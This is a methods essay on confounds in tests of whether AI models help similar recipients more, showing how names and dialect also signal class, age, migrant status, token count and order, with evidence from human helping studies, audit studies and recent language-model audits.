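# Names, dialect and demographic cues as confounds in tests of whether AI models help similar recipients more

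## What does a recipient-similarity test measure, and why does it use names and dialect?

A recipient-similarity test is an experiment that tests whether an AI model gives more help to recipients who resemble it. It is one kind of helping test, which measures how much help a model (the helper) gives a recipient in the form of advice, effort, comfort or resources. The recipient may be a person or another AI agent. Recipient similarity is how closely the recipient resembles the helper in a respect that the experimenter must name.

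In a simple version of the test, an experimenter writes a message to a language model from a tenant who has two weeks to leave a flat, fears losing the deposit and asks what to do. The experimenter sends the message several hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, signing half the copies Emily Walsh and the other half Lakisha Washington. The signature is the cue, the text that changes to signal something about the recipient. The experimenter then compares the answers, perhaps by counting words or by asking raters who cannot see the signature to score each answer for accuracy and practical use. Nothing else in the message changes, so if the answers to Emily are better by more than chance would produce, the name caused the difference.

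We can be confident that the name had an effect, but we can't tell from the message alone whether it did so by making the recipient more or less similar to the helper.

### Two hypotheses about help

The first hypothesis is that the model helps out of concern for others, where "concern" means a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about feeling. In that case, the amount of help depends on need, so a tenant with two days left gets more than a tenant with two months. At a given level of need, the recipient's resemblance to the helper makes no difference. The rival hypothesis is that the model prefers similar recipients and, when two recipients are in equal trouble, gives more help to the one who resembles it more.

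The predictions differ most when the less similar recipient has the greater need. If a dissimilar recipient is in serious trouble and a similar one is in mild trouble, concern favours the dissimilar recipient, while a pure similarity preference favours the other. The test with two signatures doesn't create this conflict because it varies only the name and keeps the stated need the same. It can reveal a difference in help that concern alone would not predict, but it cannot show how the model responds to need. A helper may also respond to both need and similarity, in which case the useful question is how much each contributes.

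Whether a model helps according to need or similarity matters for recipients whom nobody considered when testing it. The model should still help them if it responds to need, but if it responds to similarity, it would help them less the more they differed from it.

### Similarity and oneness in human experiments

Long before anyone could test software, psychologists tested whether people help similar recipients more. Krebs in 1975, and Batson and colleagues in 1981, led participants to believe that a person in need did or did not match them in personality or attitudes. The experimenters made up the match, so they could decide which participants were told of one. They also told participants how the person resembled them in particular, which a name on a letter does not do.

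Batson's work supported what he called the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic concern (feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness for someone in need) produces a motive whose final goal is the other person's welfare. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues proposed a different explanation. They argued that the conditions that produce empathic concern also lead people to see more of themselves in the other person, a sense of merged identity they called "oneness". If oneness drives the helping, the help is not selfless, because the helper is partly helping the self they see in the other person.

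Their first study asked 90 psychology students to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member, and imagine that this person had just been evicted. Each student chose one of seven offers, ranging from no help, to an apartment guide, to rent-free lodging. A pilot group had rated how much of a sacrifice each offer would be, and those ratings turned the choices into scores between 0 and 8.3. To measure oneness, students picked which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best fitted the relationship, and said to what extent they would use "we" to describe it.

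Average help rose from 1.20 for near strangers to 6.89 for family members. Oneness rose from 1.52 to 4.57 and empathic concern from 3.04 to 4.50, both on seven-point scales. The researchers used regression, which estimates how well one factor predicts an outcome while others stay fixed. Empathic concern strongly predicted help at first, with a coefficient of 0.90. Adding sadness and personal distress lowered it to 0.62, and adding oneness lowered it to 0.11, which chance could easily produce. The coefficient for oneness was 1.10.

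A second study, with 74 students and a story about orphaned children, showed the same pattern. So did a third, with 263 students and three levels of need: someone looking for a phone, the eviction, and the orphans. In the third study, more severe need raised empathic concern but not oneness, so an experiment can change one without changing the other. Closeness also mattered far more when the stakes were high. Average help differed between near strangers and family members by 0.75 points in the phone story and by 5.18 in the eviction story.

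These results are consistent, but they are weaker evidence about similarity than they may look. Cialdini and colleagues varied how close the relationship was, and a sister differs from a classmate not only in resemblance but also in obligations, shared past and the prospect of favours in return. The students also reported what they would do without having to do it. In addition, the circles and the word "we" may partly measure the closeness that the researchers varied. The pattern held among near strangers alone, which partly addresses this last problem. In that group, the coefficient of empathic concern dropped from 0.66 to 0.08 over the course of the analysis. However, the students rated oneness themselves and the experimenters did not assign it, so the regression cannot establish that oneness caused the help.

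Batson and his colleagues doubted that people ever really merge self and other, and argued that attachment may even sharpen the distinction. They published further experiments in 1997. In a rejoinder, *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*, Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1997) argued that a proper test should consider the plausible non-altruistic explanations, measure them validly and reliably, and check whether empathy is still linked to helping after controlling for all of them together. They said Batson's new experiments failed on these counts. Their own new data and reanalyses suggested that costly help comes from self-other overlap and that empathy leads to superficial help at best.

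Batson later went further and denied that similarity produces empathic concern. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, he traced such concern to two sources, perceiving that someone is in need and valuing their welfare. By Cialdini's account, the earlier form of the theory had listed similarity, along with kinship, friendship and familiarity, among the things that lead people to take another's perspective. Batson's evidence was an experiment in which undergraduate women read a newspaper article about a volunteer helping "Kayla" through rehabilitation after a badly broken leg. Kayla was described as either a 20-year-old student, a 3-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. Readers rated the student as most similar to themselves but felt least concern for her. Their average concern on a seven-point scale was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22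 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy.

So concern can rise while similarity falls, but it is less clear that similarity has no effect at all. Changing the recipient from a student to a toddler makes her less like the reader, but presumably also makes her seem more helpless, and a large effect of helplessness could hide a small effect of similarity. Batson's own explanation, that people extend parental care to whatever resembles a child, implies that the change altered more than similarity. The experiment also measured reported concern rather than help.

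### From personal matches to names

None of these studies used a name or a dialect to create similarity. Applying them to the test with two signatures requires the further assumption that belonging to the same group is a way of being similar. This assumption has some theoretical support. *Empathy, Altruism and Group Identification* argues that the supposed merging of self and other is best understood as identification with a shared group. Cialdini and colleagues saw a striking resemblance between their findings and research on favouritism towards one's own group, but they had chosen the word "oneness" specifically to distinguish a bond between two people from a feeling of group membership.

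Johnson, Gaertner and Dovidio reviewed behavioural experiments in which white bystanders could help a Black or a white victim and found no simple pattern. In a few, white victims received more help. In others, discrimination depended on the situation, and several found either no discrimination or more help for Black victims. If sharing a group predicts help this unevenly among people, who do belong to groups, it is an unreliable stand-in for similarity in general.

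Researchers originally used names to measure discrimination rather than the effects of similarity. In an audit study, they send applications or requests that differ only in a signal of identity, and compare the responses. Earlier labour-market audits in the United States sent pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. Researchers matched the actors on height, weight, age, dress and even dialect, and trained them to interview alike. Critics objected that no training could remove every difference within a pair. The actors also knew the study's purpose and could unintentionally behave in ways that produced the expected result.

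Applicants who exist only on paper avoid both problems. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation, but felt that this might convey more than race. They instead searched the birth certificates of all babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for the first names whose frequencies differed most by race. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they thought a person with that name would be. They excluded Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not identify them as African American names, although they were distinctively so in the birth records.

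In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45 per cent. The gap was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of work experience. This is strong evidence that employers treated the names differently. But the experiment did not measure similarity, which is a relation between two parties, because it varied only the applicant. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not claim otherwise. The closest they came to examining the employers' side was a comparison of locations within Chicago, where the racial gap was slightly smaller for employers in neighbourhoods with more African-American residents.

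Researchers have also applied the method to language models, which suit it well. A résumé already presents an applicant as text, which is all such a model receives. Swapping a name takes seconds, and the results can be compared with decades of research on people. Models also allow a more exact comparison, because a model that keeps no memory between conversations can receive the same request under every name on the list, as many times as the budget allows. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so researchers had to send each employer different résumés.

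Researchers turned to dialect for a similar reason. People often leave their names out of messages to a chatbot, but their wording can still suggest their background, even if they never mention it. American studies usually use African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a rule-governed dialect spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some others. The earlier in-person audits instead matched their actors on dialect to keep it from affecting the results.

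### Information equivalence

Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote that random assignment guaranteed that any gap came solely from the race manipulation. In a footnote, they said more precisely that their effects were technically about how racial the names sounded. The central problem for any test that uses a cue such as a name is that randomisation shows that the cue made the difference, but not which of the many things it suggests was responsible.

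The missing condition has a name. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, wrote about surveys that describe a scenario, change one detail and compare the answers. Such a survey is information equivalent if the changed detail alters what respondents believe about the attribute of interest and leaves alone their beliefs about the background of the scenario. In their notation, Z is the wording that a respondent sees, either 0 or 1, and B stands for the background beliefs of respondent i. The assumption is then

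B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0), for every respondent i.

A helping test relies on the assumption that the cue changes how similar the recipient appears and nothing else that affects help. When this assumption fails, the measured effect of the wording may be larger or smaller than the effect the researcher wants to know, or have the opposite sign.

Dafoe and colleagues expected the assumption to fail often because people know that attributes tend to go together, so learning about one changes their guesses about others. They described a country developing nuclear weapons to 3,080 Americans, and told some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. They then asked about ten background characteristics, including the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. The questions were about conditions ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat them as results of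 the form of government. In the basic version of the survey, the two groups' answers differed on all ten.

Telling respondents that the case was general and not about any country in the news did not help. Supplying facts about trade and alliances narrowed the differences on those points but left the others large. A story in which chance decided the outcome worked best. In it, a gunman shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president dies and the army takes over, or the bullet hits the president's shoulder and the country remains a democracy. Because only chance separates the two outcomes, the country that remains a democracy is no more likely to be rich or European than the one that does not.

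That remedy doesn't work for names, because race is not independent of a person's background and no believable story could have a lottery assign it. In another experiment, the same researchers gave a welfare applicant different names, such as Emily or Latoya. The name changed respondents' beliefs about her circumstances, including the social class she grew up in. Adding an assessment of her quality as a worker reduced the differences, but beliefs about her childhood circumstances and whether she would soon have another child still varied with the name.

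There is little reason to expect language models to do better. They learn from text in which names occur alongside places, schools, jobs and troubles, and they rely on such associations to predict text. The problem can arise even if a model holds no beliefs in any rich sense, because the name only has to change how the rest of the message affects the answer.

### What "similar" could mean for a model

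Emily Walsh's name might mark her as similar to a white human reader, since the two may share a race, a class background and a way of talking. A language model has no race, class or accent, so anyone who claims that one signature makes the recipient more similar must first specify what the recipient is similar to. There are several candidates.

| Respect in which the recipient is similar | What has to match | Could a name vary it? | Could a dialect vary it? |
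|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | The recipient's identity and the one that the model's instructions tell it to adopt | Yes, if the persona has a social identity | Yes, on the same condition |
| Assumed user | The recipient and the kind of person for whom the model writes by default | Yes | Yes |
| Writing style | The recipient's prose and the model's own | Hardly | Yes, directly |
| Model family | The developer or lineage of two AI systems | Only if it is the name of a model | Hardly |
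| Way of deciding | How the two parties arrive at a choice | No | No |

Giving the model a persona allows it to be similar to a recipient in the ordinary human sense, although the similarity is artificial. If the instructions describe the helper as a Black woman from Chicago, a recipient named Lakisha may match the persona and one named Emily may not, and the experimenter can reverse the match by rewriting the instructions. Without a persona, as in the test with two signatures, nothing about the helper corresponds to the recipient's name.

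The recipient could also be similar to the model's assumed user, though that user is harder to define. A model that knows nothing about the person writing still has to assume some kind of reader, and its vocabulary, examples and assumed legal system may suit some people better than others. A name could make the recipient seem more or less like that reader, but this is similarity to a third party, not to the helper. If answers improve when the recipient seems closer to the assumed user, the cause may simply be that the model has richer material for the reader it usually addresses, which is weak grounds for inferring a preference for similar recipients.

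Writing style is the best argument for using dialect as a cue of similarity. Chatbots mostly produce edited standard English, so a request in AAVE is less like the model's own output than the same request in standard English. But rewriting a request in AAVE also changes the writer's apparent social identity, so a difference in help could come from either the style or the identity.

The last two rows concern recipients that are themselves AI agents. Shared lineage is a fact about two systems, and an experimenter can convey it with a label. Similarity in how the two systems decide is more interesting in theory, because a helper that knows the other party reasons exactly as it does can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. A human first name carries no information about either kind of similarity, so finding that a model treats Emily and Lakisha differently does not show whether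 it favours copies of itself.

### The attribute formula

All of this fits into one line of arithmetic, which holds for every cue discussed below:

difference in help = sum over attributes k of (change the cue makes in k) × (effect of k on help)

or, in symbols, ΔH = Σₖ Δaₖ × βₖ.

Here ΔH is the average difference in help between the two versions of the cue. The attributes include anything about the recipient or the message that the cue might alter, such as similarity, apparent need, class, competence and prompt length. For each attribute, Δaₖ is how much it changes when one version of the cue replaces the other, and βₖ is how much help changes when that attribute increases by one unit and the others stay fixed.

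Under the concern-for-others hypothesis, need has a positive effect and similarity has none. Under the similarity-preference hypothesis, similarity has a positive effect. The experiment yields only ΔH, a single number that depends on many unknowns. A gap between two names can therefore arise even if similarity has no effect, and another term can cancel a real effect of similarity.

The formula also distinguishes correlated attributes from confounds. A correlated attribute is anything other than similarity that changes with the cue, so its Δaₖ is nonzero. It is a confound only if its βₖ is also nonzero. For example, Lakisha Washington is a longer name than Emily Walsh, but the difference in length is not a confound if it doesn't affect the answer. Information equivalence is the special case in which there are no confounds and only the similarity term remains. An experimenter can try to achieve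 this by choosing cues that change fewer attributes, or can measure the changes and their effects and subtract the unwanted terms.

Adding separate effects together is only an approximation, because the size of one effect can depend on another factor. In the third experiment of Cialdini and colleagues, closeness had little effect on help with a phone call but a large effect on help after an eviction. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, a better résumé raised callbacks from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent under white names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent under African-American names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. An effect of similarity estimated from mild requests may therefore not apply to serious ones, so researchers should report the level of need they tested.

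## What does a recipient's name convey besides group membership?

In the test with two signatures, an American reader will usually take Emily Walsh to be white and Lakisha Washington to be Black. The reader may also guess each woman's age, how well off her family was and whether she was born in the United States. In the attribute formula, Δaₖ is the change that the cue makes to each of these impressions. Most research on names has measured such changes by showing people a name and asking what they think of the person who has it. Fewer studies have measured βₖ, the effect of the extra attribute on how others treat that person.

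### Class

New York State birth records list the mother's race and education, so a researcher can find names that are equally likely to belong to Black children but are associated with different social classes. About 92 per cent of the children named DaQuan and of those named Jabari had Black mothers. Only 12.8 per cent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8 per cent of those who chose Jabari.

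*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) used these records to select 200 first names and asked 7,881 online respondents what race or ethnicity they associated with some of them. Respondents were less likely to read a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers tended to choose it (such as Jalen or Nia) than if less educated Black mothers did (such as DaShawn or Tanisha). The pattern was reversed and weaker for White names.

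| Mothers' education, ranked among names of the same race | Black names read as Black | White names read as white |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

The figures for white first names are low because some respondents saw them with a Black or Hispanic surname. When the surname was also white, respondents read the names as white 92.4 per cent of the time.

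People seem to infer race partly from class. Gaddis ran a regression that held the share of Black mothers constant, to rule out the possibility that less educated mothers simply choose names that hardly any white family uses. The odds that a respondent read a Black name as Black were still 2.84 times as high for names in the lowest quarter of mothers' education as for those in the middle half. For names in the highest quarter, the odds were 0.43 times as high as for the middle half.

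An experimenter who wants the clearest racial signal will therefore tend to pick Black names from less educated families and white names from more educated ones, which widens the class difference between them. Adding a surname can strengthen the racial signal without changing the first name. Respondents read Black first names as Black 75.0 per cent of the time when they stood alone, 82.5 per cent with a Black surname and 66.5 per cent with a white one. Washington and Walsh are strong signals because, in the 2000 census, about 90 per cent of Americans called Washington were Black and about 96 per cent of those called Walsh were white.

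Mothers' education describes the families that use a name, but people who see the name may not know it. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, therefore ran five surveys of 1,004 to 5,631 people each and collected 151,899 judgements of 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. In three of the surveys, respondents guessed the education and income of a person with the name. Their estimates were highest for white and Asian names, lower for Black names and lowest for Hispanic names.

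Those three surveys asked about race before education and income, which may have encouraged respondents to rely on racial stereotypes. The largest survey asked only about social class, and white names again ranked above Black and Hispanic ones. Ratings varied widely within each group, and a few Black names averaged above middle class while a few white names averaged below it, but the bulk of the Black and white distributions did not overlap.

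A natural remedy is to state the recipient's circumstances, but readers may still infer class from the name. In the fifth survey, Crabtree and colleagues told 1,858 people that the named person had a high school degree or a bachelor's degree from either a state school or an Ivy League university. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names. The difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates but did not disappear. The message from our tenant doesn't mention education, so the name could influence a reader's guess even more.

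*Signaling Class* (Gaddis, 2023) reports two further experiments, in which 7,695 respondents made 82,321 judgements of social class from names. The demographic patterns in birth records had a large effect on the class that people attributed to Black names and little effect for white names. Replacing Lakisha with Nia could therefore change a recipient's apparent class considerably, while replacing Emily with another white name may change it little. Two laboratories that tested the same model with different but reasonable lists of Black names could find different gaps in help for this reason alone.

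Whether it is a defect that names signal class as well as race depends on the question. Crabtree and colleagues pointed out that assumptions about class may be part of how racial discrimination works, in which case removing them would remove some of what an audit study is meant to detect. They also warned that using names matched on class to isolate race requires assuming that perceived race does not itself cause perceived class. The combined signal is less useful in a test of recipient similarity, because a response to class is not a response to similarity unless the experimenter has specified that the recipient resembles the helper in class.

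### Class in the Bertrand–Mullainathan list

Few researchers have compiled their own lists of names. Of the 89 audit studies that Gaddis found in a September 2016 search, 37.5 per cent had reused either the Bertrand–Mullainathan names or a popular list by Levitt and Dubner. Tests of language models also reuse existing lists. For *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) invented 150 people looking for a flat in New York and gave three models 120 real listings to choose from for each person. Lo sent the same request with no name, with a white-sounding or a Black-sounding name from the Bertrand–Mullainathan list, or with a mention of a housing voucher.

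In an appendix, Lo sorted the names by the mothers' education in Gaddis's data. Of the 18 white-sounding names, 11 fall in the highest quarter, seven in the middle half and none in the lowest. Of the 14 Black-sounding names, 12 fall in the middle half, two (Latoya and Tamika) in the lowest quarter and none in the highest.

These ranks compare each name only with others of the same race, so "middle" means a different level of education in each group. Gaddis cites Californian birth records in which children with more distinctively Black names tend to have less educated parents. Names of equal rank from different groups would probably still differ in class, so the real imbalance is probably larger than the counts show.

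The original list is also more uneven in class than the one Lo used. Lo had dropped four Black-sounding names as unusual in class, but later found that only Lakisha and Latonya were in the lowest quarter, while Kenya and Tremayne were in the middle half. With all four restored, the Black-sounding half of the list has 14 names in the middle half, four in the lowest quarter and still none in the highest. Individual entries may be wrong, because Lo read the quarters from bold and italic type in Gaddis's table. Lo's appendix places Tanisha in the middle half, though Gaddis gives it as an example of a name that less educated mothers choose.

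The names made almost no difference to the recommendations. Across the three models, 47 of 48 planned comparisons between identity conditions showed no effect after correction for multiple testing. Lo argued that the imbalance makes this result more convincing, because race and class should both have worked against the Black-sounding names.

That argument holds only if seeming poorer leads to worse recommendations. A model could instead look harder for cheap flats for someone who seems short of money, which would offset a racial penalty. The only comparison that remained significant after correction gives this some support. Mentioning a voucher reduced the excess rent of Claude Opus 5's picks by $27.60 a month, although Lo considered the change too small to separate from ordinary variation between runs. The models also had to choose from a fixed list, so a name had less chance to affect their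 recommendations than it would in an open request for advice.

### Age and immigration

Names also suggest age, which is easier to overlook. For *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) had 830 online raters judge up to ten names each from a set of 228. The average age estimates ranged from 16 for Cayden to 67 for Deloris. Raters were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white. Johfre deliberately included 21 names that were disproportionately common among Black men born between 1900 and 1920, but found no name that signalled both old age and being Black.

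The Bertrand–Mullainathan list has this problem too. Raters thought its Black-sounding names belonged to significantly younger people than its white-sounding ones, even though both sets came from babies born in the same six years. Birth records can't correct this, because people's impressions of age follow them only loosely. Johfre found, for instance, that raters underestimated the age of people called Anna, Catherine, Charlie and Carrie, names that have been popular for a long time. An experimenter who matches names by year of birth may therefore still compare a recipient who seems 30 with one who seems 45. A model might explain more to a tenant who seems younger, on the assumption that this is a first lease, and the explanation would count as extra help if help is measured by word count.

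In Johfre's data, names signalled class only weakly, which appears to contradict Crabtree and colleagues. But Johfre asked how much education the person's parents had, while Crabtree and colleagues asked about the person's own education, income or class. The two studies also used different names, so both results could be right.

Names can also suggest that someone has migrated. In *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, Landgrave and Weller (2021) reported that names changed perceptions of minority, socioeconomic and migrant status together. Americans are more likely to take a person with a Hispanic surname for a migrant or a non-citizen if the first name is Spanish than if it is English. In a helping test, a model that treats a tenant as a recent arrival might add advice about documents or explain how deposits work. The model would be responding to an assumed circumstance,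 but the experimenter could not distinguish this from a response to similarity.

### Do people act on the extra signals?

A name can suggest low income and still be a fair test of racial discrimination if the people being tested don't act on that suggestion. Class would then be a correlated attribute but not a confound. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola (2017) set out to show that this was true of American state legislators.

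Butler and Homola returned to an earlier audit study that had sent legislators 6,951 emails asking for information. The emails came from 123 invented people, of whom 46 had white names, 42 Latino names and 35 Black names. With so many names, they could compare replies within a racial group as well as between groups. They looked up the first names in a commercial database of voters, which had records for nearly 9.3 million people who shared them. For each name, they calculated the party preferences of its real bearers and a score for their political resources, which combined income, education, housing and voter turnout.

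Among names of the same race, those with better-off bearers did not draw more replies, as they should have if legislators favoured people who seemed richer or more politically useful. All 15 correlations within racial groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and their average size was 0.099. Among white legislators, the correlation between a white name and the reply rate was 0.33. Squaring these figures shows that race accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in reply rates between names, and a typical alternative factor for about 1 per cent. White legislators also remained less likely to answer Black and Latino names when Butler and Homola controlled for resources and party.

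This is good evidence against the explanation that the racial gap arose because legislators closely tracked the actual resources of people with each name. It is weaker evidence against class explanations in general. With 35 to 46 names in a group, a correlation must reach roughly 0.3 to be distinguishable from zero, so the test could have missed an effect of class nearly as large as that of race. The reply rate for each name was also noisy, because it was based on 51 to 66 emails.

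The database records the actual characteristics of people with each name, but legislators can respond only to the characteristics they infer. If legislators assumed that everyone with a Black name was poor, apparent class would be the same for all 35 Black names. Comparing those names could not reveal the effect of that assumption, and controlling for their real differences in income would not remove it. The analysis also did not cover age or migrant status.

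Landgrave and Weller audited state legislators and also studied how people perceived the names they used. They found that perceived low socioeconomic status was related to reply rates both across and within racial categories. Perceived status is the more relevant measure, but as Crabtree and colleagues noted, the study covered perceptions of only 12 names, all male, with four from each group. One unusual name can easily skew a comparison among four.

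Studies of legislators therefore provide evidence on both sides, and neither result necessarily applies to other helpers. Legislators have an interest in votes and donations that a language model answering a tenant does not share. Butler and Homola's design is still worth copying, because using many names is practical when the helper is a model. An experimenter could send the same request under several hundred names and test whether, among names of the same race, the help varies with the social class each name suggests.

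### What models associate with a name and what they do

A model may associate different things with two names and still give the people who have them the same help. Suppose that a model, asked to guess, assigns Emily to a private school and Lakisha to a state school. In that test, the model has only the name to go on. A request for help usually contains other facts that bear on the answer, and the association may have no influence once they are present.

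*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured both steps in the same models. It used Chilean surnames because families in Santiago with certain surnames are concentrated in wealthy neighbourhoods. It compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones. Because elite surnames also tend to be unusual, it included ten rare surnames without any known status to separate status from rarity.

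Abdullah X measured association by asking eight models to divide 100 points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. It measured decisions by having the same models score 192 invented applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The evidence for each applicant stayed the same while the surname changed. "Leakage" in the title means that the score changes with the surname.

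| Model | Extra points for high status, elite minus common surnames | Change in decision score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −0.034 |

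All of the eight models except GPT-5.4 Nano clearly assigned higher status to elite surnames than to common ones. All eight assigned higher status to elite surnames than to rare ones, so rarity doesn't explain the association. The effects on decisions were tiny by comparison. For five models, Abdullah X showed that the effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, a limit set in advance. The estimates for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano were too imprecise to show this. Llama 4 Maverick slightly favoured elite surnames, by an amount close to the limit, although its association between elite surnames and status was among the weakest.

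When the instructions allowed the models to answer that a surname was not enough to go on, GPT-5.4 Mini declined to guess every time, even though it had shown a difference of 40.80 points when forced to guess. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred status for every elite surname and for none of the others. The same model could therefore appear highly class-conscious or indifferent to class, depending on which of the three questions a researcher asked.

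Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effects was 0.20. With so few models, that is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. Across 80 surname-model pairs, the correlation was 0.07, also indistinguishable from zero. The study is a single-author preprint, and Abdullah X does not include the planned repeat runs or the planned English version, because the project had exceeded its budget.

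The decisions were also more structured than most helping tasks. In the main version, the models received four kinds of relevant evidence with explicit weights, so a surname had little room to affect the result. A version without the weights also showed no reliable difference between elite and common surnames, but it still asked for a score based on supplied evidence. In answering an open request for advice, a model has to decide what to mention, how much to explain and what to assume about the writer, so a status association could matter more there. The results don't establish that names are harmless in helping tests, but they do show that a model's answers about a name's status are poor grounds for calling status a confound, because those answers are evidence about Δaₖ and not about βₖ. The same caution applies to the human surveys, as Crabtree and colleagues acknowledged, because employers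 and landlords read names without being asked to think about class.

### Familiarity and the number of tokens

Familiarity affects human readers too. In Gaddis's survey, Black respondents recognised Black names as Black somewhat more often than white respondents did (79.6 against 75.1 per cent). A language model's familiarity with a name depends largely on how often the name occurred in its training text. Models read text in units called tokens, and the tokenizer, the program that divides the text, typically keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. A name that forms a single token has its own representation, while the model has to assemble a split name from pieces that also occur in other words.

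In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) ran 5,748 first names from American voter files through the tokenizer of BERT, an early language model. White names and male names were the most likely to remain a single token. A comparison of white and Black names could therefore partly be a comparison of shorter and longer token sequences.

To separate the effects of demographic group and number of tokens, An and Rudinger inserted 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. They generated wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent", and recorded how often each word misled the model when a given name appeared in the question. They then tested whether a name's profile of errors could be used to predict which of two groups it belonged to. For BERT, the predictions were close to 100 per cent accurate in most comparisons, whereas guessing would be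 right about half the time. The profiles distinguished Black women's names from white women's names even when every name was a single token. They also distinguished Black women's names of one token from those of three.

Race and token count thus each had an effect when the other was held fixed. But the method detects consistent differences, however small, and does not show who would receive more help. Name frequency may also explain part of the token-count effect, since the two are correlated. The results were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split names differently from BERT. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in the other models. All three models are now mainly of historical interest.

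Recent work suggests that the difference in tokens persists but may matter less. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) covers nearly half a million first names and 12 tokenizers used with large language models. A name's odds of being a single token were multiplied by 2.94 for each standard deviation increase in log frequency and roughly halved for each standard deviation increase in number of letters. Demographic groups still differed after adjustment for frequency and length.

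In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to choose between two names, and the names they preferred had about as many tokens as the average name. This finding comes from a plot of average token counts, which showed so little effect that the researchers left token count out of their statistical model. The order of the names mattered most, with models between 2.49 and 22.08 times more likely to choose the name that came first. Gender had the next largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race.

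Token count could still affect the length or quality of advice, because choosing a name is a different task from helping the person who has it. Anyone with access to a model's tokenizer can easily count the tokens in every name before the experiment starts. The effect of order is a more immediate concern for tests in which a model divides its help between two named recipients. Unless each name comes first equally often, a preference for the first name mentioned may look like a preference for one recipient.

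## What changes when the recipient's message is rewritten in another dialect?

Rewriting a message in another dialect changes the request itself, whereas replacing the name Emily with Lakisha changes only the signature. Putting the tenant's message into AAVE changes its grammar and spelling and usually makes it less formal. It may also make the writer seem less educated, and it can shift what the message means. More of the Δaₖ terms in the attribute formula are therefore likely to be nonzero than with a name swap, and they include differences in the model's task as well as in the writer.

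### One request in two dialects

Suppose that the tenant writes in standard English:

> My landlord calls me at work. He says he's going to keep my deposit, and he isn't answering my questions. What should I do?

A version in AAVE could be:

> My landlord be callin me at work. He say he finna keep my deposit, and he ain't answerin my questions. What should I do?

The rewriting uses features that Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested one by one in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. A native speaker might well use fewer of them in such a short message.

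| Standard English | AAVE | What the form does | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| calls | be callin | "Be" marks something that happens regularly | Meaning, if the reader takes it for "is calling" |
| answering | answerin | The spelling reflects a pronunciation | Formality and number of tokens |
| says | say | The verb has no third-person ending | Apparent education, if the reader takes it for an error |
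| he's going to | he finna | "Finna" marks the immediate future, and "is" drops out | Urgency, because the landlord may seem about to act |
| isn't | ain't | It negates the verb | Formality and apparent class |

None of these forms is a mistake in AAVE, but a reader who judges them by the rules of standard English may think they are. Both versions have 24 words, so a length check would not tell them apart. "Finna" is the most problematic change for a helping test because it may make the loss of the deposit seem closer, which could lead even a model that responds only to need to answer the two versions differently.

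### Callers who sounded Black or white

Speech gives an experimenter more control, because two people can read the same script in different accents. Samuel Gaertner and Leonard Bickman used this in their 1971 wrong-number study. A stranger phoned people in the New York City area, apparently by mistake, and asked them to make a call for him. White residents helped less often when the caller sounded Black.

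Gaertner repeated the experiment for his dissertation, *A Telephoned Call For Help* (Gaertner, 1970), with registered members of the Liberal and Conservative parties in largely white areas of Brooklyn. The caller asked for Ralph's Garage and said his car had broken down on the parkway. When he learned he had the wrong number, he said he had just used his last dime and asked the person to ring the garage for him. One of Gaertner's assistants answered the garage's number. Only people who rang it and passed on the message counted as having helped.

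Of the people who stayed on the line long enough to hear about the last dime, 84.3 per cent helped a white caller (172 of 204) and 64.5 per cent helped a Black caller (129 of 200). The gap was 27 points among Conservatives and 12 among Liberals, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

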